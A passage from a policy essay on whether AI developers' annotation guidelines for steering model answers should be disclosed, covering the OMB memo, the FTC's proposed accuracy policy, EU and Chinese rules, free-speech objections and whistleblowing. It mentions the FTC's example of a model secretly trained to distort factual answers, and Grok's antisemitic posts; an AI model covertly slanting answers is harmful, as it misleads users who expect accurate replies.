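Annotation guidelines aren't on either list. An agency could probably ask for them as part of a vendor's training activities, but OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, and a vendor might argue that its guidelines qualify. The memo also doesn't require anyone to publish what an agency obtains. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny.

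Under the last item in the enhanced list, an agency can ask a vendor which changes it made to satisfy California, the European Union or China, but the list has no equivalent item for changes made to satisfy the US federal government. A vendor that rewrote its guidelines to win federal contracts might not have to mention it.

The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for many agencies, has also been drafting a standard clause for AI purchases. Its March 2026 draft included the unbiased AI principles, according to Winvale, a consultancy for government contractors. The agency issued a new draft in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). That version was still a proposal in July.

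### Could undisclosed steering count as deception?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a legal theory that would cover companies with no federal contracts. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared as a proposal on 7 July 2026, with comments due by 31 July. The FTC (2026) said its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments, and that Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have followed.

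*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Arnold & Porter, sets out the FTC's argument that AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they steer answers towards a goal that users didn't request and wouldn't reasonably expect. In the FTC's view, these companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's goals. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

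A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A line buried in the terms of service might not be enough. Ordinary factual errors caused by the limits of the technology aren't deceptive under this theory, although a company could still be liable for misstating how often they occur.

The theory depends on deliberate design, so annotation guidelines could be important evidence in a case. The FTC can demand internal documents when it investigates a company, and the company would find it hard to explain an instruction to favour one side as a technical limitation. The same standard should apply to an instruction to look for "woke ideology" as to one that promotes equity. In either case, a court might have to decide whether the instruction introduced a slant or corrected one.

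A final statement wouldn't create new legal duties by itself. The FTC would still have to show in each case that a company's representation, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. The FTC suggests that federal law overrides state laws that force companies to deceive consumers, with Colorado's AI law as its main example. But the Colorado law concerns automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, so it has little bearing on a chatbot's political answers.

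### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation covering the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, and a guideline that tells graders which answers to prefer seems relevant to it. The public receives much less, mainly a summary of the training content. The Act doesn't specifically require developers to publish annotation guidelines.

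Chinese regulators have the most explicit power to require disclosure. Under rules in force since August 2023, they can require a company to explain its annotation rules during an inspection. The 2025 standards set out much of what those rules should contain, so inspectors can check that developers are steering their models as the state wishes. Compulsory disclosure limits steering only if someone outside the government also sees the guidelines.

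### Arguments over compulsory disclosure

One argument for requiring disclosure is that companies with partisan guidelines have the least reason to publish them voluntarily. Tests of a model's answers are not a substitute, because they rarely establish whether the company intended the model's political lean. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that disclosure would also help users take a chatbot's lean into account.

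Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, is mostly critical of the FTC's proposal but accepts part of this case. He calls the concern genuine because people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives they wouldn't expect. He supports several parts of the proposal but thinks others depart from the FTC's established approach to deception.

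Groups that rarely agree with each other want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other civil rights organisations call for this in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, does the same in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026), where its lawyer argues that the Constitution doesn't let the agency act as a "Federal Truth Commission".

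*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two digital rights groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, makes the fullest argument. The groups argue that a language model has no unaltered, accurate state that a developer could return it to, because making a usable model requires choices at every stage. They believe the First Amendment protects those choices, much as it protects a newspaper's decisions about what to print. They argue that people would be outraged if an agency judged whether a newspaper had put ideology before accuracy and, if so, made it carry a disclaimer.

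They also object that the required disclosure isn't a plain fact, because a company would have to announce that it had put an ideological aim ahead of accuracy even if it sincerely believed otherwise. The president of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, likewise calls this compelled speech.

These objections are strong against an official standard of accuracy but weaker against publishing documents that already exist. The three groups accept that the government may be able to require companies to disclose facts, including system prompts, because disclosure wouldn't force a company to write anything new or take a side. They cite a 2026 survey by Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. They think requiring standardised summaries of models might also be lawful, and that test scores could become suitable once researchers agree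 on reliable tests.

The groups don't discuss annotation guidelines, but the same reasoning could apply, since a guideline is also an existing text and publishing it wouldn't require a company to call itself biased. Readers could compare each guideline with the previous version, so they wouldn't need an unaltered model for comparison. But a court might see guidelines as closer to a newspaper's instructions to its editors, and companies could argue that the guidelines are trade secrets. If a law required companies to publish their guidelines, some might write bland ones and give annotators the real instructions in training sessions or calls.

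Free-market groups take a middle position. In R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer agree with the FTC that differing state laws are a burden, and count more than 1,800 pending AI-related bills, most of them in the states. But they oppose what they call "algorithmic speech policing" by federal officials. The Cato Institute sees free speech problems in state laws and urges the FTC to use its own powers with restraint.

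### Can rules against steering steer models?

A rule against bias can push models in one direction. EFF argues that the 2025 executive order tries to strong-arm companies into changing their models to fit the administration's ideology. The order's wording gives this some support. It uses diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. It has no comparable list of conservative ideas. OMB's memo is more neutral because it restates the principle without that example.

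A developer that wants federal contracts could reasonably conclude that a progressive slant is riskier than a conservative one and rewrite its guidelines to avoid it. Apple deleted its section on systemic racism four months before Trump signed the order, so the order can't have caused that edit, but it gives other companies a clearer incentive to make similar ones. No published test shows whether models have shifted in response, and OMB's disclosure list wouldn't necessarily reveal such a change.

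Selective enforcement could have the same effect as a one-sided rule, because companies will notice whom the government punishes, whatever the reason. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC took no action against xAI over Grok's "white genocide" and antisemitic posts, and that the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract soon after the antisemitic posts. They contrast this with the treatment of Anthropic, which Trump called a "radical left, woke company" in February 2026 when he ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was also in a dispute with the military over its terms of use, and the FTC hadn't yet proposed its theory when the Grok incidents occurred.

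The risk of political pressure on developers is greatest when officials judge whether a model's answers are neutral. A rule requiring every developer to publish its guidelines and the dates of any changes, with no official judgment of the content, would reduce that risk. It would also expose edits made to please a government, whichever party was in power.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

So far, leaks have revealed more about working guidelines than any law has. The reporting on xAI and Apple depended on internal documents, which have an advantage over a published constitution because nobody wrote them for the public. But a leaked document may be incomplete or out of date, and the person who leaks it chooses what reporters see. A leak that included successive versions, training slides and graded examples would be much more informative than a single page of instructions.

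Annotators who leak guidelines may break confidentiality agreements, and whistleblower laws fit their situation poorly. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. A slanted answer about the minimum wage isn't such a risk, and most annotators don't have the safety roles the law covers. The EU's general whistleblower rules protect contractors as well as employees who report breaches of the AI Act. A political slant wouldn't in itself breach the Act, but giving regulators false documentation might.

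Federal contracts may be a stronger route. Vought told agencies to make the relevant disclosure requirements a condition of payment. Under the False Claims Act, an insider can sue a contractor on the government's behalf over knowingly false statements that matter to payment, and keep a share of any money recovered. An annotator might have a case if they saw a partisan guideline in use while the vendor described a neutral one to an agency, although nobody appears to have tested this in court.

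As models take over more of the grading, fewer people will see the rules, so the public will probably learn less from leaks and depend more on what companies publish or let auditors inspect.
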